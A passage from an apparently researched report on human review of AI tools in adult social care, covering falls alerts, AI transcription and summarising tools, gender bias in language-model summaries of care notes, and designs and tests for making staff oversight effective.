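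The evidence on feedback comes mostly from the laboratory. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people who learned immediately whether each prediction was right did fairly well compared with an algorithm, while participants in studies without this feedback did considerably worse. Judges get partial feedback at best, because they never learn how the people they detained would have behaved. The weaker judges' reaction to a single violent case suggests that people can draw the wrong lesson from an occasional vivid failure.

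Incentives can change how often people follow a score without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She thinks mistakes harm judges less when there is a recommendation, because they can share the blame. Staff in Colorado faced no professional penalty for ignoring the tool.

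### Which conditions hold in adult care

A social worker who has visited Mrs Hall has the kind of extra information that helped in Colorado, but the person who receives a falls alert may not. At Cera, the carers who visit clients answer questions in an app about the clients' wellbeing. The predictions use those answers, but the falls alerts go to branch staff. A branch worker who has never met the client may have less information than the model uses, so she should ring the carer before dismissing an alert.

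Staff time limits how many alerts a team can discuss. In the example of 1,000 home-care clients with about 58 alerts a week, one worker who spent five minutes on each alert would need nearly five hours. A team of five that discussed each one for 15 minutes would use more than 70 hours of staff time. A council with a long waiting list would have time to discuss only the unclear cases, where Colorado's teams also seem to have gained most.

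Feedback would be easier to arrange than in the bail courts because services record falls and hospital admissions. A manager could regularly tell staff what happened to the clients whose alerts they dismissed. These clients received no visit that could have changed the outcome, so their results are the fairest test. The manager should report results for many clients together, to avoid the overreaction seen among judges, and compare them with the level of risk at which a visit is worthwhile. This kind of feedback is not possible for care awards, which have no comparable outcome to report.

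Staff in adult care often have incentives to accept the software's output. A worker who dismisses a falls alert may be blamed if the client falls. Some employers may also pressure staff directly; lawsuits in the United States allege that managers pressed staff to keep to a model's predicted length of stay. Staff who disagree may then work around the software. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which child welfare caseworkers dealt with tools' errors by manipulating the inputs as well as overriding the results. A manager who sees few overrides therefore cannot assume that staff agree with the scores.

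## Interviews with social workers and audits of summarising tools

Evidence on summarising tools comes from interviews, in which staff describe how they use the draft summaries, and from audits, in which researchers compare the software's summaries with the original notes. These tools are hard to study in the way researchers studied the Allegheny hotline. A manager can compare a risk score with the figure a worker replaced it with, but often only the corrected version of a summary goes into the case file, so nobody can count the errors the worker caught or missed.

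### What staff told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Researchers on the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* project asked why councils were adopting AI transcription, how social workers used it and how councils evaluated it. They published the results in February 2026 as *Scribe and prejudice*. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a legal-advice organisation, the study covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025. Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers in adult or children's care who had used the tools. The others were with managers who bought or evaluated the tools, and with experts from industry and universities. The researchers did not interview people who receive care.

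Most of the social workers said the tools saved time, but the amount varied widely. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the range in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes now and then. Some could work close to a nine-to-five day for the first time in years. Others said they listened better when they didn't have to take notes, and one used the time she gained to ask children how their day at school had gone.

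Some staff recorded visits and used the software's summary, some recorded visits but wrote the report themselves, and others recorded no one and dictated their own notes to the tool afterwards. Social workers who dictate have already chosen what matters, while those who use a summary of the recording leave much of that choice to the software. The number of users in a council therefore does not show how much of its records the software has shaped.

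Even the keenest users had seen errors. In the most serious case, a draft described signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Bruff said the social worker removed the passage before the record went on to the council's system. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, refers to false warnings of this kind in official records. Bruff's account of a single case, caught in time, is probably more accurate because he worked on the study.

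Other drafts misspelt names or named the wrong people. Some described the weather or the family's pets when the social worker needed a record of how the parents' arguments were distressing their child. One social worker called her tool's wording about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. CASCAIDr adds that the tools made errors when transcribing people with some accents and dialects.

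### Two-minute checks and hour-long checks

Councils and suppliers expected a social worker to check each draft before it entered the record, but they had no shared idea of what the check should involve. Some social workers read the draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the draft into the council's system. CASCAIDr mentions checks that took an hour.

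A social worker who reads 250 words a minute can read a 500-word summary, about a page, in two minutes. Reading the transcript of a 6,000-word conversation would take her another 24 minutes. A two-minute check can therefore catch a summary that looks wrong, but it can't establish that a plausible one matches the conversation unless she remembers what people said.

The time saved also depends largely on how long social workers spend checking drafts. Suppose a social worker writes up five visits a week by hand, spending 90 minutes on each, and a tool takes over all the writing. She saves over seven hours a week if she checks each draft for two minutes, but two and a half hours if she checks each one for an hour.

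Reported savings are hard to interpret without this information. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot of Magic Notes saved up to nine hours a week on average. He requires staff to edit every note, but did not say how long this takes them. The council plans to repeat an earlier survey of how staff spend their working hours. This should help, but the earlier survey covered children and families staff, so it cannot provide a baseline for the pilot, which was in the adult support and protection team.

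Morgan made training compulsory but left staff to decide whether to use the tool. The council trained 1,100 people, of whom about 300 use it regularly. Those who chose to use it may gain more from it than their colleagues would, so the average gain among regular users is a poor estimate of what the rest would gain.

Morgan did not want to use the saved time to cut costs, but he knew of areas that had given social workers more cases, which also means more drafts to check. If managers assign new cases on the assumption that every check takes two minutes, a social worker who needs an hour for a difficult draft will have to take that time from other work.

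By August 2026, councils still had no agreed standard for a proper check. Contributors to Lacey's briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, which is not formal research, asked what meaningful review involves, how much auditing AI output needs and how a record should show that software helped to draft it. They also warned that banning AI tools could lead staff to use them unofficially.

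Four of the six discussions behind the briefing were with technology suppliers. Contributors are also anonymous, so readers often cannot tell whether a point came from a council or a company selling technology.

### Where councils allow the tools and who takes the blame

Some of the councils in the Ada Lovelace study ban AI transcription in statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity and safeguarding work. Others permit it if the person consents and the worker reviews the output. Dumfries and Galloway chose its adult support and protection team for the pilot partly because the team's work was statutory and complex, and partly because it had many vacancies. Banning and permitting the tools in this kind of work are both reasonable. An error probably does the most harm here, but delays and exhausted staff also do harm, and CASCAIDr reports almost no systematic evidence on how the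 tools affect the quality of decisions.

Some police forces ban the tools in meetings with social workers and children, and health services' own rules treat AI transcription as a clinical device. Several social workers said they would not record someone with paranoia or schizophrenia because the recording would distress the person.

The same social workers are responsible for the finished record, and they told the researchers that they accepted this as part of their professional ethics. But inaccurate notes could expose them to "professional or legal repercussions", according to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Bruff asked whether they should also answer for choices that technology companies make in Silicon Valley, a question close to Ben Green's objection about blame.

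No interviewee reported AI errors in their own finished records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been more careful than average. Still, their colleagues presumably also thought they had caught every error, and the experiments on over-reliance give little reason to trust that confidence.

Managers could catch some of these errors when they review records, depending on what they look for. In Dumfries and Galloway, first-line managers make sure that records are personal to the child or family and do not look as though AI wrote them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, however, wants AI-generated records to be easy to identify, perhaps with a watermark. A later reader can at least take stiff, clinical wording as a sign that the text may need checking. Staff remove that sign if they fix the style but leave the errors.

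### Carers' views of checked and unchecked notes

In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) tested whether human review makes the tools more acceptable. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed answers from 1,102. Half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment, and one in ten had been assessed themselves.

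Each participant read about Alex, an invented person with mobility problems who becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment. In one version the social worker types notes. In another, software records the conversation and summarises it, and the social worker makes sure the summary is accurate. In the last, she uses the summary without checking it against the recording. Participants then rated the fairness of the process on nine measures. The table gives the average ratings for six of them, on a scale where 3 is the midpoint and higher is better.

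| Measure | Social worker's own notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Transparent process | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Enough control for Alex | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected privacy and confidentiality | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| Collected only the minimum information | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |

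The unchecked summary did significantly worse than the checked one on every measure except collecting only the minimum information. That exception makes sense, because a later check does not change how much the software has already recorded. The checked summary did about as well as the social worker's own notes on six of the nine measures, but worse on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information.

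These carers read that the social worker had confirmed the summary's accuracy and corrected it where necessary, so the check they approved of was a thorough one. The experiment had no version in which the social worker skimmed the summary for two minutes. In a real assessment, the client would not know which kind of check the social worker had done. Public support for human review is therefore not evidence that it happens, though it gives councils a reason to make sure that it does.

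Meers and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative. Fewer than 8% of participants were 65 or over, although a large share of adult social care clients are older people. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that the strongest objections came mostly from older participants. A sample closer to the people who receive care might therefore have been less favourable.

The researchers also analysed participants' written comments and identified four attitudes. Enthusiasts expected better notes and more attentive social workers, but even they wanted to keep the human check. Cautious adopters would accept the tools under certain conditions. Pragmatists disliked the tools but thought overstretched services would adopt them anyway. The resistant group objected mainly to AI in social care, which they saw as depending on human contact.

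Many cautious adopters wanted the assessed person to receive the summary and be able to correct it. Mrs Hall was in the room and knows best what happens at her house at night, so she might notice an omission the social worker missed. Someone with dementia might need a relative to go through the summary with them.

### Omission, inference and invention

How a reader can find an error depends on its type. A transcription error is a wrong word, which a reader can confirm by listening to the recording. An invention is a statement with no basis in the conversation, like the passage about suicidal thoughts. An inference is a conclusion that the software draws from what someone said, which may be right or wrong but which nobody stated. An omission is a relevant fact that the summary leaves out.

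Suppose the note of a visit to Mrs Hall reads:

> Mrs Hall washes and dresses herself. She gets up twice most nights and holds on to the furniture. Her daughter sleeps over when she is not on night shift, about half the week. Mrs Hall stopped going to her lunch club after her friend died.

From this, a summarising tool produces:

> Mrs Hall is independent with washing and dressing. Her daughter stays overnight to support her. Mrs Hall has low motivation to socialise.

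A conscientious reader might check each sentence of the summary against the note. The first sentence matches the note, and so does the second, because the daughter does stay overnight. The third is an inference, and the reader might replace it with what Mrs Hall actually talked about, the friend's death.

The social worker has checked every word of the summary and still not noticed that Mrs Hall is unsteady at night and alone for about half the week, facts that would support a request for fourteen hours of care instead of ten. To find such omissions, she has to check that each fact in the note appears in the summary. That takes longer because the note is longer than the summary, and a full transcript would be much longer still.

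If a summary leaves out the furniture, the social worker who made the visit may still remember it, but a funding panel that reads only the summary will not know about it. Omissions are also more likely to go unnoticed when software condenses years of old case notes, because the worker who asks for the summary may never have read the originals.

Morgan compares Magic Notes to a Dictaphone with a typist and says that his council does not ask it to analyse anything. The comparison is fair for a transcript, but a summary leaves out most of a conversation, and choosing what to leave out requires a judgement about what matters. Transcription and inference are hard to tell apart in practice because the same product can do both and put the results in one document.

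Social workers leave things out too, especially when they write up a visit at the end of a long day. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues tested an AI scribe called Care Fish with four social workers in home care for older people in South Korea. Over two weeks, it picked up information that the social workers had missed during interviews. The trial was far too small to show how often this happens, but it suggests that the fairest way to judge an AI summary is to compare it with the record the same social worker would have written without it. The Ada Lovelace interviews could not provide that comparison.

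### The same care note about a man and a woman

Omissions are easier to detect when two summaries should contain the same facts. Rickman (2025) used this idea in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* to test whether language models describe men and women with identical needs differently.

The notes came from assessments of older people in one London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman chose notes of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would not be comparable if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, corrected each note's spelling and then rewrote the note as if it were about a person of the other gender, changing little more than names, titles and pronouns. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs.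 Four models then summarised both versions of each note at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

The test uses a standard called counterfactual fairness, which a model meets if changing only the person's gender would not change the probability of any output. Language models vary their wording from one run to the next, so two summaries can differ by chance. Rickman therefore counted words across thousands of summaries and adjusted the results for the large number of comparisons.

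Two of the models dated from 2024, and their results were very different. The table shows how often each used words on three themes.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Google's Gemma used about 5% more physical health words for men than for women, and 8% more mental health words. Both differences were statistically significant, while Llama 3 showed no significant differences on the same measures. Gemma also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more often for women, typically to say that they managed well despite their impairments.

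Individual pairs of summaries show how this could affect a care decision. In one, Gemma described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent and able to maintain her personal care despite her limitations. In another, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications". In both pairs, the original notes differed only in gender.

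In the 3,702 summaries Gemma generated for each gender, the word "complex" appeared about once in every 22 summaries of men and once in every 35 of women. Many women would be unaffected by this difference, but the summaries of a few could omit a detail that would have made someone act quickly.

A social worker reading about the woman with "health complications" would see a true and fluent sentence. The social worker might find it vague and look up the diagnoses, but a single case would not reveal the bias, just as it would not reveal that a falls tool misses more men than women.

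Rickman measured the models' summaries but did not establish why they differed. Differences in the text developers used to train the models, or in how they adjusted them, could be responsible. The two older models in the test, BART and T5 from 2019, tended to include different facts for men and women. For example, BART included in one woman's summary that she made unwise decisions about her care, but left this out of the man's. Gemma more often changed the wording. It tended to begin a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", and a man's with the man himself. If a summary has a length limit, the opening used for women may leave less room to describe the person's condition, but this is a guess.

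Newer models were not reliably fairer, since Gemma showed the largest differences of the four. A model that does well on one kind of text also may not do well on another. Rickman cites one study that also found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma, and another that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. A council therefore needs the model tested on care notes like its own, and tested again when its supplier changes the model. Research in health care gives little reason to assume that a model will pass. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 16 studies that tested for gender bias, and 15 found it.

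Rickman also checked for invented medical details by searching each summary for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original note. This search found 18 cases in nearly 1.6 million checks, one for each term in each summary. Gemma's extra health words for men therefore mostly described facts in the original notes that it had left out for women.

Invented medical terms would seem more common to a council than the rate suggests. The 18 cases amount to one in about 1,600 summaries, so a council that produced 10,000 summaries a year would get about six. The search would miss other kinds of invention, such as a fall that never happened. It would also miss a summary that said a person had dementia when the note had ruled it out, because the word was already in the note. The models worked from typed text, so the study leaves out errors that begin with misheard speech.

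Four features limit how far the results apply to the tools councils use now. The notes came from one authority and were much shorter than a full care record. Llama 3 wrote both versions of the notes that it later summarised, which may have helped it treat them alike. All four models are now old, and a council's product may use none of them. However, Rickman found the same contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 with about 400 artificial notes, so the contrast is unlikely to be peculiar to the original records.

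### From a faulty record to a care decision

Rickman argues that women could receive less care if staff rely on summaries that play down their needs. Meeting the person should correct some of the false impression, but he thinks it would be optimistic to expect this to correct all of it. The audit could not test this argument because nobody made a care decision from the summaries. It also did not include a social worker, who might have restored the missing facts before the summary reached the file.

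The people interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute study worked on real cases, but they could describe only the errors they had noticed, so someone who overlooked Mrs Hall's nights alone would have had nothing to report. The researchers could not say how often AI errors enter care records, and they did not trace any error through to the care a person was awarded.

Councils could have collected some of this evidence themselves, but according to CASCAIDr, most have measured hours saved, completed assessments and waiting lists instead. Time is easier to measure than small errors in an assessment. However, Bruff said that a few better-resourced authorities had carried out thorough evaluations that included people with experience of care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the Institute calling current approaches to ethics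 and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

Researchers could measure the harm by having two groups of assessors set care hours for the same visits, one from the full recordings and the other from summaries that social workers had checked in their normal way. If the second group awarded fewer hours, the difference would show how much care people lose through omissions that remain after human review, and researchers could compare it for women and men. They would need a third group, working from social workers' own notes, to find out whether the software omits more than people do. They would also need permission to keep and replay the recordings, and people who find recording distressing, such as some people with paranoia, would probably be missing from the results.

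## Design studies of review and override

If omissions get past a social worker's normal check of a draft summary, her council can change when she first sees the draft, what else is on the screen, how much work it takes to disagree and who settles disputes. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, mostly outside social care. For others, they have only asked reviewers what they would like.

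### Judging before the output appears

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a case before they can accept the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them. In one, participants gave their own answer before seeing the software's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they requested it. The 199 participants, all in the United States, looked at pictures of meals online and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

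The table compares these versions with having no AI and with a screen that gave the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Complexity rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

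People who had to think first caught more of the AI's errors, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. The three ways of making people think first did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that writing down an answer first works better than a delay.

Overall accuracy hardly changed because the forcing functions also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. The averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, participants were right about 67% of the time if they had to think first, compared with 72% if they saw it at once. If a tool were wrong in 1 case in 20, then in 1,000 cases thinking first would produce about 10 more correct decisions among the 50 cases the tool got wrong, and about 48 fewer among the 950 it got right. This is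 worthwhile only if accepting a wrong result does about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true for an award that leaves someone alone at night, but the estimate comes from lay people choosing ingredients.

Forcing functions are also unpopular. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. Participants who liked and trusted the meal software more did worse when its suggestions were wrong, so a staff satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a review screen. The added time may be small for a short task. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, exploring the evidence instead of seeing a recommendation added about 20 seconds per decision, but forming a view of someone's care hours would take much longer.

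*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants. These decisions are closer to social care than decisions about meals are. The failure was particularly marked among participants who did not enjoy demanding thought.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for AI-drafted text. The 214 participants received writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, along with an AI's plan and draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental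 effort. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but combining the two types seemed to be ineffective or even harmful. A council that adds a question to its summary screen should therefore try one about assumptions, and avoid adding more.

### What the screen shows

A falls tool can display an instruction to visit a client, or it can report that the client's risk has risen and leave the decision to staff. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which participants agreed with the software more when it gave instructions than when it gave neutral information. Neutral wording therefore seems better for a tool that raises many false alarms.

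Displaying the software's level of certainty has mixed effects. In another study from the same review, clinicians made better diagnoses when they could see this level, but did worse when it was high. A branch worker who sees "95% certain" might decide not to ring the client's carer.

*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A list of the factors behind a recommendation of ten hours of care may therefore not help, because the social worker still has to work out the hours herself. A link from each sentence of a summary to the matching passage in the transcript probably would. These links can't reveal omissions, but the software could help with those by shading the parts of the transcript that were not used in the summary.

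Telling workers which data is missing should also help, though none of these experiments tested this. If the screen shows that a bed sensor has sent no readings since Tuesday, or that the funding form has no question about help at night, the worker knows where to rely on her own knowledge.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing functions still explain only the machine's own recommendation. It proposes support based on the hypotheses the person is considering. For Mrs Hall, the software might show the evidence for and against both ten and fourteen hours, whereas an ordinary explanation would justify only the ten.

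### The effort of agreeing and disagreeing

If staff must give a reason only when they override the software's recommendation, accepting it is easier. Asking for a one-line reason for either decision would make the effort more equal. No experiment described here tested this change on its own. *Check the box!*, a study of AI that shortlists job applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked affected the quality of their decisions, which suggests that discouraging checks makes decisions worse.

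Reviewers may also put their effort in the wrong place. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with twelve psychologists and computer scientists who had experience marking students' work. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. In a second session, they drew the screen they would have preferred.

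Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and later preferred to concentrate on extreme or borderline results. Two of the four groups designed a screen with a single button to finish, instead of accept and reject buttons for each test. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them. Such a design could suit a manager looking for patterns in a batch of finished records. It would be wrong for care awards, because the ICO's draft guidance requires meaningful human involvement in each decision.

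The reviewers' feelings affected which errors they wanted to find. One felt guilty about taking marks away from students. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and found the work more satisfying. Social workers may likewise look harder for awards that are too low than for those that are too high.

Faas and colleagues combined the workshop results with a theory of work design, which asks whether a job is stimulating, gives people mastery, autonomy and contact with others, and makes tolerable demands. Their twelve design considerations include varying the cases, making the reviewer's role clear and showing the effect of each correction. The researchers did not measure how many wrong marks participants caught, so the considerations are better evidence of what reviewers want than of what makes them accurate.

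### Second checks and specialists

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second human review for consequential actions, with the reviewer's role kept separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. In a council, a team manager who has to stay within budget benefits when a low award stands. If only that manager can approve an increase, the social worker has to escalate to someone with a reason to refuse. A practice lead with no budget responsibility would be a better reviewer, and could review reductions as well as increases.

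The choice of route also depends on how often cases will need it. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises setting escalation paths and override procedures for each system separately, because even technically similar systems can have different effects. The advice is sensible but general, and has no evidence behind it. Staff need to respond to a daily falls alert within hours, while a disputed summary can usually wait until someone has listened to the recording. Where frontline staff cannot change a result, as with Australia's locked funding algorithm, every justified exception has to go through the escalation route.

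Software can help to choose cases for specialists. One marker in the workshops wanted to begin where the AI was least confident, because "they need me most" there. The medical review gives this some support, since explanations helped experts but not other people when AI advice was uncertain. A council could therefore send low-certainty funding results to an occupational therapist, with the reasons attached. But this rule would miss mistakes in results that the software rated as certain, so the therapist should also receive a random sample of those.

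### Time, targets and three months of oversight

If a council counts only completed assessments, a social worker who spends half an hour finding an error appears less productive than a colleague who misses it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding good review and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, but they have not tested these changes. A council could still record checking as a separate task and exclude the number and cost of overrides from individual appraisals. It would have to monitor the cost of overrides across the whole service.

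Reviewers with enough time and fair targets may still not pay attention, because reviewing can be dull. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course where an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises. As well as teaching and marking, the tutors read anonymised conversations between students and the assistant, and had to comment on the assistant's behaviour in at least five each week. The researchers observed twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

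The tutors could manage the workload and largely choose how to do it, but they found it repetitive. They also had little idea whether their comments changed anything. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- A filter let tutors choose conversations, for example by length.
- Tutors could save a conversation for later.
- An inbox gave them feedback on their own comments.
- They could share interesting cases with one another.
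- They could send a message to a student.
- The researchers used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and several said that sharing cases gave them a sense of community. Ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the other. However, ratings of how connected the task was with other people stayed the same or fell for seven. Tutors also still doubted whether their comments mattered, since the assistant's instructions had changed only once.

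Tutors also noticed that they gave contradictory comments on similar conversations, because nobody had specified how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show such disagreements, but someone in charge has to set the standard. Councils likewise need to set a standard for summaries. If managers have not decided whether "low motivation" is acceptable in a record, two careful social workers can disagree about whether to delete it.

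The study had only eight participants, who used the new features for about three weeks, and it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. It is still a useful warning to councils that social workers may stop reporting faults if they never hear what happened to their reports.

### Testing the check with planted errors

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works or compare different designs. A checklist can confirm that a screen has an override button, but not that staff would use it when they should. The experiments require expertise that many councils may have to bring in from outside.

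One method is to plant known errors and count how many of them staff catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) compares this with the testing of medical laboratories, which face sanctions if they do not analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside samples from real patients. In social care, the safest approach is to plant invented cases in a training copy of the system, so that a missed error cannot affect anyone's care.

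*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure from chemistry that a council could adapt. Someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and then introduces a single error into another copy. An experienced social worker might write an accurate summary of an invented visit, have a colleague confirm it, and then delete the sentence about unsteadiness at night. Because only one thing has changed, the tester knows exactly what a reviewer missed.

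The procedure also compares how many planted errors staff find in their usual work with how many they find when asked to look for them. If they find 35% in their usual work but 80% when asked, they can recognise the errors but aren't looking closely enough, so more time might help more than training. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, tested whether clinicians rejected unsafe advice or asked a senior colleague for help. A council could also count a correct escalation as a success.

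A sample used to test reviewers needs many correct outputs as well as errors, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The errors also need to look plausible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these mistakes, so asking staff how confident they are cannot replace testing them.

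Small samples give imprecise results. If a team catches 12 of 20 planted errors, its catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%. If it catches 60 of 100, the interval is 50% to 69%. Twenty cases are too few to judge one worker, though they could reveal a serious problem in a team. The results also cover only the types of error that were planted, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

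*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that gets through every stage of checking. Suppose a council plants 50 errors in draft assessments. An automatic check finds 20, social workers find 15 of the remaining 30, and managers find 3 of the last 15. Twelve errors, or 24%, would reach the file. Testing only the social workers would show that they catch half of the errors that reach them, but not the share that gets past the whole process.

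### Why override rates mislead

An override log records how often staff replaced an output. In the invented example below, two teams have the same override rate but need different responses.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs | 6 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 5 | 4 |
| Right outputs overridden | 1 | 2 |
| Override rate in the log | 3% | 3% |
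| Wrong outputs left in place | 1 | 36 |

A team may override few of a tool's outputs because the tool is good and staff are alert, or because the tool is poor and staff accept nearly all its mistakes. A council seldom knows how many outputs were wrong, so it cannot tell from the override log which explanation is true. Planting errors would show whether staff catch mistakes, and independently assessing a sample of the team's cases would show the tool's error rate.

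Changes in the override rate over time are also hard to interpret. A falling rate may mean that a model change worked, that staff are tired or that they have found another way to get the result they want. A rising rate may come from drift, a new type of client or a manager who encourages staff to challenge the software.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, whether complex cases take no longer than simple ones, and whether staff stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. Any of these may mean that attention is weakening, but experienced workers may also become faster because they know what to check. Staff who know that reviews are timed can leave a page open while they do something else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.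 The records are also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could later use them in appraisals. A council could reduce both problems by analysing team totals and agreeing with staff on limits to how the records are used.

### An illustration for a home-care falls alert

In this hypothetical, untested design, a home-care branch receives 60 falls alerts a week. If the review list contained only clients with alerts, staff would know the software had flagged each person before making their own judgement. The branch therefore adds 10 randomly chosen clients without alerts and doesn't show staff who has one. Alerts that someone may already be on the floor bypass the list and go straight to an emergency response.

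The branch worker rings the carer who last saw each client, asks what has changed and records "visit", "no visit" or "unsure". The screen then shows any alert, the recent events behind it and any missing data. The worker makes her final decision and gives a one-line reason, whatever she decides. To dismiss an alert, she needs a verifiable fact, such as a hospital stay. Otherwise a nurse decides the same day. The worker can add a visit without approval if one is available.

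Reviewing the list takes nearly six hours a week at five minutes a client. Sending ten alerts to the nurse adds an hour if each takes six minutes. Managers allow for this time and do not count dismissals or extra visits against individual staff. Each month they tell the whole team what happened to clients whose alerts the team dismissed.

Staff can usually guess whether a person has an alert, which weakens the design, because six in seven people on the list have one. Adding more clients without alerts would make guessing harder but take more time. At ten a week, a service with 940 such clients would also need almost two years to review each of them once, so the sample will prevent few missed falls. It mainly gives staff practice in judging people whom the tool has not flagged.

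### An illustration for an AI-drafted assessment

In this second invented and untested design, Mrs Hall's social worker spends three minutes after the visit listing facts that the assessment must include. She writes down the unsteadiness at night, the nights without the daughter and the friend's death. The draft opens only after she has finished the list.

The software links sentences in the draft to their sources in the transcript and shades transcript passages that the draft left out. It marks sentences without a source as inferences, which the social worker must support or delete. It also displays one question for her to answer: "What does this draft assume about Mrs Hall's situation?" Her own list shows that the draft assumes there is help every night. She corrects the draft and then reads the main points to Mrs Hall, who can make changes.

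If the draft involves mental capacity or safeguarding, a specialist also checks the relevant passages against the recording. A dispute about the ten hours goes to a practice lead who does not manage the budget and has two working days to answer. In the meantime, the council can arrange temporary help at night.

An ordinary check might take three minutes for the list, two to read the draft, fifteen to trace and correct it, and five with Mrs Hall. For five visits a week, this would take just over two hours, almost five and a half hours less than writing by hand at 90 minutes a visit.

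The list only helps with facts the social worker remembers, and a social worker with an unreliable memory may trust the list too much. Before adopting the design, the council could randomly assign staff to use either it or their usual check on the same invented visits. It would then compare how many planted omissions each group found, how many correct sentences they wrongly changed and how long they took.

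## The inquiries into Australia's home-care funding algorithm

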